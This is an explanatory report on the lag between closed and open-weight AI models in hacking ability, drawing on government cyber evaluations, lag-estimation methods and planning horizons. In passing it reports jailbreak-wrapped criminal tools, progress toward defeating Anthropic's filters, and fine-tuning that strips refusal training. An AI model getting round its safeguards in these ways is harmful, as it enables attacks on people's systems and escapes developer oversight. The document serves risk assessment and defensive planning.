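# How long frontier AI hacking ability takes to reach open-weight models, and how to plan by it

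## Closed models, open weights and the time between them

AI models that write software can also break into it. The models most capable of this have so far been closed, meaning that people can use them only through services the developer controls. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have followed months later. During that delay, the developer of a closed model can refuse to help an attacker, monitor what the attacker does or close the account. Once an open-weight model works as well, the attacker no longer needs the developer's service. The length of the delay therefore matters to anyone who has to fix software, defend a network or judge how dangerous a new model is.

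### Two ways to release a model

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts and which determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude from the American company Anthropic, keeps the weights private, and customers use the model by sending requests to the developer's servers. An open-weight model, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguishes open-weight models from strictly defined open-source AI, which requires the developer to publish the training data and code as well. Most open-weight models don't meet that standard, but the difference hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are enough to run the model.

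Safeguards are the measures developers take against misuse: refusal training (teaching the model to decline harmful requests), filters, monitoring and account bans. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, with different safeguards. A small group of vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights and strict filters. In Fable 5, a detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which decides whether to block it. If a request is blocked, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

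The safeguards have a large effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that the model without safeguards produced a working attack in 88.4% of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.8% of the time, which is roughly what a member of the public would get. In another set of tests, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a general method of defeating the filters in a brief trial.

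A developer can also act after release. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It bans accounts and can switch a model off, as it did on June 12, 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

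A developer that has published its weights can take none of these steps. The filters are separate programs, so anyone who runs a private copy of the model can leave them out. The developer receives no traffic from that copy to monitor, has no account to close, and cannot recall the copy. De Gregorio adds that investigators will struggle to trace an attack to a particular model. Companies that host open-weight models for customers may add their own controls, but users can avoid these by running the model elsewhere.

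Open-weight models are released with their refusal training intact, but further training can remove it. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that open-weight models retrained in this way gave substantially more help with crime scenarios, although it rated the practical help from current models with complex crime as minimal overall.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the developer's loss of control over an open-weight model as permanent. It also sets out the benefits of open weights, which let organisations keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and rely on a version that no provider will change or retire. The same freedom allows for unrestricted actors, meaning anyone who can use a model without the developer's consent, monitoring or safeguards.

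### From a single flaw to a whole attack

"Hacking ability" covers several skills, and a model can be strong in one and weak in another. The research group Epoch AI warns in particular against conflating vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, with exploit development, which is writing code that uses the weakness to gain unauthorised access or control.

In early 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Its successor, Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment.

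An exploit is only part of an attack. An intruder also has to survey the target, get in, find valid accounts, gain higher privileges, move between machines (lateral movement) and finally steal or destroy something. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* notes that human operators spend hours or days on such steps, and that some stages slow a campaign much more than others. A model that speeds up one of the slow stages may therefore speed up a campaign more than its score on an average task would suggest.

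A narrow cyber task tests one self-contained skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI sorts its narrow tasks into four difficulty levels, from those suited to a technically minded person with little security knowledge to those that need an expert with ten or more years of experience. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a complete multi-step attack. Results on both kinds of test depend partly on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

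Ranges are more realistic than narrow tasks, but the networks in them mostly lack defenders who notice an intruder and respond. AISI therefore limited its verdict on Mythos 5, which Anthropic printed in the system card, to saying that the model could attack small company networks with weak security if it already had a foothold inside. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed a newer closed model, GPT‑6 Astra, above the company's "Critical" threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

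### Criminals and state services

What a model adds depends on who uses it. A state intelligence service employs specialists, can spend months on one target and may be able to get a capable model without a customer account. A low-resource criminal has little money, training or organisation. De Gregorio points out that such criminals already buy ready-made skill, as phishing kits or rented ransomware. A capable model is more flexible than these because it can adapt to each target system.

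Some evidence suggests that this levelling has begun. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares what the users did with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small difference given the gap in their abilities.

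The most dangerous users still stood out by the software they built around the model to link one stage of an attack to the next. In a state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, the operators had Claude Code, the company's programming agent, do most of the work and stepped in only at a few key moments. The sample is limited to people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity left enough detail to study.

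The other difference is access, which is probably more important for planning. The security vendor ThreatDown (2026) found that many AI tools sold to criminals either wrapped a mainstream model, using a trick to get past its refusals, or resold access by passing requests along. If the underlying model is closed, its developer can break the product with a better filter or a round of bans once it notices the misuse. An open-weight model of equal ability would remove that dependence on the developer, though state services would gain less from this than criminals.

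### A documented finding of uplift

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean help towards serious harm that a person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. Criminal-tier uplift is the ability a model adds to attackers with little money, skill or organisation. Developers already watch for something similar. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared its members' safety policies and found two recurring cyber thresholds: a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out an entire attack alone. The members have not agreed on what "significantly" means, so whether a model meets the first threshold depends on what a given test measured.

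The clearest published example comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and began with a negative result. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial commissioned by AISI and run between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, three chains of hacking challenges. Half could use leading closed models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI.

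Access to AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest chain, it raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of the technical group who finished by 5 points, but most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The models' safeguards were on. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

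The results changed within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened mostly when a process hung. Both models were on sale to the public. Anthropic later noted that Opus 4.6 has no filters that block cyber requests.

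This is strong but indirect evidence of criminal-tier uplift. No novices took part in the second round, so Sperisen and colleagues infer what a novice could do from how little skill the prompts required. People in the trial used chatbots, while the retest used an agent that can run commands itself, so some of the improvement may come from the agent's harness. The target systems were also passive, with nobody defending them.

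The challenges were also much easier than the hardest work in the field. Opus 4.6 solved all of them but almost never produced a working exploit against Firefox. The finding therefore applies to systems whose owners have not installed available fixes, which is roughly what Sperisen and colleagues conclude. It is little evidence about new attacks on well-maintained software.

For those, the evidence about non-experts is thinner and concerns a stronger model. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way of running code on someone else's machine, left it overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. This is an anecdote about professional software engineers at the company that built the model, with no comparison group. They presumably worked without the filters that customers face. A petty criminal is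 a different sort of user, but that difference has little chance to affect the result when an overnight run needs only one request.

### Preparation time and the planning horizon

When RAND published its result, Anthropic could limit the risk by putting filters on its models, as it did with later ones, or by banning people who used them for break-ins. Once a downloadable model can solve the same challenges, the result holds for every unrestricted actor, and no developer can limit the risk. This change is easy to miss because the wording of the finding can stay the same.

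AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare, before the same abilities may become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic had this in mind when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first. OpenAI likewise planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then to other defenders.

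Whether the window is long enough depends on how fast defenders can use it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the owners of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. The company's disclosure process allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, which is a large share of a window that lasts months.

The planning horizon is the time left before planners must assume that unrestricted actors have a capability. It is usually shorter than the full preparation time, because preparation time starts when a closed model first shows the ability, not when somebody documents it. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and RAND published its retest on June 25, so about four months had passed before anyone could read the finding and act on it. Calculating the horizon requires the date a closed model reached the ability,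 which is usually on record, and the date a downloadable model will match it, which has to be estimated.

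## How a difference in capability is turned into months

Researchers convert AI models' test scores into time by working out how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. For hacking ability, AISI estimated four to seven months in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven for October. These figures describe how long open-weight models took to match past closed models. They are a weaker guide to how long the newest closed models will stay ahead, which is what a planning horizon depends on.

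### Look-back lag and catch-up time

The look-back lag is the age of the closed frontier model that today's best open-weight model equals. To find it, a researcher takes the best open-weight score and looks up when a closed model first reached it:

look-back lag = today's date − date a closed model first reached the best open-weight score

The catch-up time is the time from a closed model first showing a given capability to a downloadable model matching it. For a score S:

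catch-up time for S = date an open-weight model first reaches S − date a closed model first reached S

Planning requires knowing the catch-up time. When RAND reported that Opus 4.6 could solve its hacking challenges, defenders needed to know when a downloadable model would do the same. A look-back lag of five months would have meant only that the best downloadable model was about as good as the best closed model of five months earlier. Most studies report the look-back lag anyway because both of its dates are known, while the catch-up time for the newest and most dangerous capabilities has no end date yet.

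An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 on a hacking test in November, 50 in February and 80 in April, and the best open-weight model scores 50 in June. The look-back lag in June is 4 months, because a closed model first scored 50 in February. The catch-up time for a score of 80 is more than 2 months, because a closed model scored 80 in April and no open-weight model has reached that score by June. These results set no upper limit on the catch-up time.

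Statisticians call an observation like this censored. The usual example is a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive. The researchers know these patients survived at least until the trial ended, but not how long they will live. Leaving them out would make the treatment look worse than it is, because the patients who live longest are the most likely to be left out.

Catch-up times have the same problem. In June, a capability from April has a known catch-up time only if open-weight models matched it within two months. Averaging only the completed cases therefore leaves out slow ones, especially among recent capabilities. Counting a capability that is still unmatched as "2 months" would also make the average too short. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for censored data, records it as "longer than 2 months" instead. But with only a handful of leading models a year,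 even a correct method leaves a wide range of possible answers.

### What a jump at the frontier does

If closed and open-weight models improve at the same steady rate, the look-back lag is a good forecast of the catch-up time. In the example, it is not, because closed models jumped from 50 to 80 in April. The look-back lag in June would be 4 months whether the April model had scored 55 or 80, since it depends only on when a closed model first scored 50. But if open-weight models gain 5 points a month from June, the catch-up time for the April model would be 3 months if it had scored 55, which they reach in July, and 8 months for its score of 80, which they reach in December.

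Similarly, in 2026 AISI matched the open-weight models of that spring and early summer to closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will replicate those jumps. A look-back lag of four months in June was therefore compatible with a much longer wait for an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview, or with a short one if open-weight developers made a jump of their own.

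### Why the lag grows between releases

The look-back lag grows even when nobody releases anything, because the closed model that the best open-weight model equals gets a day older every day.

Suppose that each new open-weight leader is 4 months behind on the day of its release and that a new one appears every 2 months. The lag starts at 4 months, grows to 6 just before the next release and then drops back to 4. Its average over time is 5 months. In general:

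average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a real example, based on an index of general ability. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

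Published figures disagree partly because the lag is measured at different times. AISI compares release dates, which captures the lag at its lowest point. Epoch AI averages the lag in general ability over every day of a five-month period, so its figure includes the time spent waiting for the next release.

The wait for the next release also matters for planning. Suppose again that each open-weight release is 4 months behind, that releases are 2 months apart and that closed models improve smoothly. A release on June 1 then matches everything closed models could do by February 1. If a closed model first shows an ability on February 2, open-weight models don't match it until the August 1 release, almost 6 months later. Catch-up times therefore range from 4 to 6 months and average 5, so a forecast that uses the 4-month lag at release is on average a month too short.

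### Four ways to convert scores into time

**Matching to the nearest closed model.** The simplest method is to give open-weight and closed models the same tasks, find the closed model with the most similar results and count the months between the two release dates. If an open-weight model from June performs like a closed model from February, the lag is 4 months. AISI used this method. It needs no assumption about the pace of progress, but its precision is limited by how often closed models are released. If a leading closed model comes out every three months, an open-weight model that falls between two of them could be matched to either, which changes the lag by three months.

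**Item response theory.** This method comes from educational and psychological testing, where it estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, uses its simplest version. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

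probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CAISI draws its charts on a scale where a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of solving a task, so:

ratio of the odds = 10^(gap in points / 400)

A closed model that leads by 200 points has about 3.2 times the odds. If the open-weight model solves a certain task half the time, the closed model solves it about 76% of the time. To turn the gap into months, a researcher fits a straight line to the scores of successive frontier models and divides by its slope:

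lag = gap in points / points the frontier gains per month

If the frontier gains 40 points a month, a 200-point gap is a lag of 5 months. CAISI fits trend lines of this kind to the scores of American and Chinese models, but for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it reported which model was closest on the scale.

The method can compare models that did not all take the same tests, because it accounts for the estimated difficulty of each task. This let CAISI include older models and tests, and fill in one model's missing score from a subset of the tasks. But the method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them gets a score in the middle, so its estimated lag may be wrong for both skills.

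**A composite index.** Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It scores only models with at least four benchmark results. Epoch AI has also built a similar index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

The conversion again divides the gap in scores by the frontier's yearly gain. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between the best closed and the best open-weight models on the general index. In a later analysis, it found that the frontier had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The lag is therefore 8 / 14 × 12, or about 7 months.

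Yet Epoch AI's own estimate for the same period was 4 months. It refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results to measure the uncertainty in the scores, then compared each day's best open-weight model with earlier closed leaders. It counted the open-weight model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to 6 months. Under the 5% rule, uncertain comparisons can count as matches, so noisier data produce a shorter lag. This can make open-weight models look closer than they are, though for planning that is the more cautious error.

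**A time-horizon trend.** A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it can complete with a given reliability. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, applied the idea to hacking and read each model's horizon off a fitted curve. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

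If horizons grow exponentially, they double in a fixed time. The lag is then the number of doublings between the two models multiplied by the doubling time:

lag = log2(closed horizon / open horizon) × doubling time

Suppose the best closed model has a horizon of 8 hours and the best open-weight model has one of 2 hours. The closed model's horizon is four times as long, which is two doublings. AISI estimated in February 2026 that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, which makes the lag 9.4 months. Its November 2025 estimate of 8 months would make the lag 16 months. The capability gap is the same in both calculations, and only the estimated doubling time differs.

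A lag in months can therefore shrink because closed models are improving faster, even if open-weight models are no closer in ability. At a doubling time of 8 months, a lag of 4.7 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as open-weight models can. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the same lag means they can handle tasks twice as long.

Time horizons are also hard to measure when a model can solve even the longest test tasks. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt. AISI could not tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model became unreliable, so the numerator of the ratio in the formula is uncertain for the most capable models.

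### One set of scores, several lags

The invented example shows how much the methods' results can differ after a jump in scores. Its closed models scored 40 in November, 50 in February and 80 in April, and its open-weight model scored 50 in June.

| How the lag is calculated | Calculation | Lag in June |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the first closed model to score 50 | February to June | 4 months |
| Time since the best closed score was last 50 | April to June | 2 months |
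| Gap divided by the closed models' pace before the jump | 30 points / 3.3 a month | 9 months |
| Gap divided by a pace fitted to all three closed scores | 30 points / 7.6 a month | 3.9 months |

Raschka uses the first calculation. Epoch AI's daily method resembles the second, because it uses the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. In the example, the best closed score stayed at 50 until April, so the second calculation starts counting two months later than the first.

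The last two rows differ only in whether the April jump is counted as part of the trend. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were far above its earlier trend lines, were an isolated break or the start of faster progress. Until results from more models show which is right, any lag calculated from a slope depends partly on a guess.

All four rows describe the past pace of closed models. Estimating when open-weight models will reach 80 requires their own future pace:

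catch-up time = time since the closed model's release + remaining gap / open-weight gain per month

At 5 points a month, this gives the 8 months calculated earlier. For time horizons, the second term becomes log2(closed horizon / open horizon) × the doubling time of open-weight models. The result is a forecast because it depends on a pace that nobody has observed yet.

### Choices that move the answer

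**Announcement or weights.** A developer may announce a model, offer it as a hosted service and publish its weights on three different dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) records that Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Raschka counts to the weights and puts Kimi K3 95 days behind. Counting to the announcement would make it 84 days, and Epoch AI's index data list the model under the earlier date, July 16.

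The difference can be much larger. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early model, 264 days before releasing the weights of the largest version. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported high cyber scores for GLM-5.3 while Z.ai was giving access only to selected security partners. For unrestricted actors, the relevant date is when the weights are released.

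Even that date may be too early for some attackers and too late for others. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips to run Kimi K3, more than a petty criminal is likely to own. Commey therefore suggests also recording when a particular kind of user can run the model. A state service may not need to wait for the weights if it can steal a closed model or buy access through an intermediary.

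**Public or internal models.** Companies have closed models internally before customers can use them. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one reason its lag estimate may be too short. A model can also improve without changing its name. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed both of AISI's cyber ranges and was the first model to complete the second.

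Counting from the internal date makes the lag longer but does not change the day an equivalent open-weight model appears. A planner who adds a lag counted from public releases to the date of an internal test will get a match date that is too early.

**Token budget.** Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model that may use more tokens can try more approaches. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when Lyptus Research raised the budget of the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus Research found, this increase equals about 10 months of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the lag.

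Giving both models the same token limit removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. AISI found that the newest models gain disproportionately from more tokens, so a low limit may hide part of a closed model's lead. However, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI repeated its comparison with more tasks and 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

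The same number of tokens also costs more on some models than on others. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore give the open-weight model nearly twice as many tokens, which would shorten the lag if the model could make use of them.

**Harness.** CAISI ran its agent tests with a simple standard harness, which makes scores comparable but may understate what a determined user can achieve. AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not tune the setup to them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AgentFlow, a project that searched automatically for better harnesses, as a case where the harness contributed much of an open-weight model's performance. Attackers can keep improving the harness after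 the weights are released, so an unchanged open-weight model may reach a given level months after its release.

A closed model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it, so CAISI tested closed models with their external filters switched off, although it left their refusal training in place. Leaving all safeguards on would lower closed models' scores much more than those of open-weight models. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

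Fable 5 shows how large the effect could be. Opus 4.8 answers its blocked requests, so in a test with the filters on, an open-weight model only as good as Opus 4.8 could appear to have caught up with Fable 5. That comparison is the relevant one for someone who cannot get past the filters, because it shows whether the open-weight model would add anything to what they can already use. Estimating when Fable 5's full ability will be available outside its developer's control requires a comparison with the filters off.

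## Government tests of open-weight models

Between July and October 2026, government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan published tests of four open-weight models: DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. These are among the best-controlled comparisons, because the testers gave closed and open-weight models the same tasks and could often run the closed ones without their filters. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, was four months behind closed models on self-contained tasks and almost seven months behind in a complete attack. In July, open-weight models were still far worse at writing exploits than the newest closed models, but GLM-5.3 made up much of the difference in August.

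### Seventy self-contained tasks

AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, but it first publicly estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in a July 2026 study. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. Each model had 5 attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks included finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

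Of the 70 tasks, 18 are at AISI's easiest level, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years of experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and only 8 suit an expert. The average success rate therefore depends mostly on easy and moderate tasks.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable closed models of four months earlier. AISI reports that this held at all four difficulty levels. But the expert level has only 8 tasks, so a single task that one model always solves and another never does shifts the gap between their scores at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

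DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, uses the same results to place V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That would put the lag between five and about eight months.

AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its new figure is 4 to 7 months, which combines results on narrow tasks and cyber ranges. On narrow tasks alone, the new lags are 4 and 5 months, both below the earlier range.

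This is good evidence that the lag narrowed, because the same institute measured both periods. But it covers only two new models, and if Clark's reading is right, V4-Pro's lag may fall within the old range. Some of the narrowing may come from faster progress in closed models.

### A complete attack on a simulated network

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model began with access to the network and made 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI then calculated the average number of steps each model completed.

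GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The cause matters because an attacker might overcome poor planning with a better harness or by directing the model personally, while a missing skill is harder to replace.

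On this cyber range, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was behind the best closed models of the time in hacking ability. V4-Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months. AISI's headline gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for both open-weight models, but on this range that figure fits only GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 was the model that mattered to a planner in July, because attackers could choose the best open-weight model available. V4-Pro had come out about two months earlier, and if it was the leading open-weight model until June, the lag for complete attacks was longer than seven months during that time. V4-Pro's result also weakens the case that the lag on ranges has narrowed, because it could fall within the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months, and AISI gives no separate 2025 figure for ranges.

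AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges than tasks, although its other ranges gave broadly similar results.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. V4-Pro was the cheapest, at about $1.19 for a full run on the range, compared with $85 for either Opus model. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI calculated these costs:

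| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help with tasks the model sometimes solves, but less with a step where it stalls every time.

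*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the range results for Kimi K3. The two institutes published it on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights, and ran only some tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models.

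Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. AISI had concluded nearly the same about Mythos 5, so this conclusion can apply to models that differ greatly in ability.

Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. In AISI's earlier tests, GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version of Mythos Preview in 6. GPT-5.5 dates from April, so if one success is enough, an open-weight model caught up with it in about three months. Matching GPT-5.5's reliability is a stricter requirement, and 10 runs are too few to check it, because one success in 10 is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

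An attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed may need only one success. On a real network, the nine failures could alert the defenders, but "The Last Ones" doesn't penalize a model for setting off security alerts. UK AISI and CAISI also point out that the designers built a path through the network, which a real network may not have.

The two institutes reported Kimi K3's results on only this range. AISI has a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the later version of Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular, a private security firm, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed 3 of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

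### Exploits for a browser engine

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published it on July 17. It found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on several cyber tests combined. AISI had found the same match on its narrow tasks, and because the two institutes used different tests, their agreement makes the four-month figure more credible. In general ability, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four in hacking.

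Against newer closed models, the difference was large. The assessment gives scores on two public tests, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive.

**ExploitBench**, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The test awards credit for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to reading and writing memory at will. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. A model can therefore earn a fair score without taking control of the target.

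**CTF-Archive** has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver usually breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. CAISI took them from a platform developed by Arizona State University and scores models by the share they solve.

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. On CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, so Mythos Preview had about three times the odds of solving a challenge. CAISI also tested GPT-5.5, which scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and 70.5% on CTF-Archive. It estimated DeepSeek V4-Pro's CTF-Archive score at 32%, based on a subset of the challenges.

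These gaps are compatible with a four-month lag because closed models improved sharply in April, only about two months after Opus 4.6 came out.

In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, somewhat better than GLM-5.2's 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models was widest at the most serious level, arbitrary code execution. Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 flaws, while UK AISI and CAISI report that the leading models did so on 20 on average.

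The joint assessment does not express this gap in months. It places Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 in overall cyber ability, but its estimate for Kimi K3 comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

GLM-5.3 was the first of these open-weight models to produce exploits at the top level in the published results. Z.ai announced it in mid-August and, Axios reported, planned to withhold the weights for two weeks. CAISI published an assessment of the model on September 17. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assessment found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

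Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on October 30. A Japanese newspaper article, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), reports both tests. The Japanese institute gave each model one attempt per flaw. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, against 5.22 for Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts.

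The table shows all the official ExploitBench scores as percentages.

| Model | US test, July | UK–US test, July | US test of GLM-5.3, September (best of three) | Japanese test, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 24.4 | | 21.0 |
| Kimi K3 | | 32.2 | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | | | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | | | |
| GLM-5.3 | | | about 61 | 52.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | | | |
| Leading US models, average | | 76.2 | | |

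Scores from different columns are only roughly comparable. GLM-5.2 got similar results in all three of its tests, but Opus 4.8 scored more than five points lower in Japan than in the United States.

Even so, GLM-5.3 appears to have come close to Mythos Preview on this test. Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3's weights from late August, so the catch-up time would be four to five months. AISI had declined to predict whether open-weight models would replicate the April jump, and GLM-5.3 seems to have replicated most of it for this one skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for the same model, 6 to 7 months, on Epoch AI's broader cyber index.

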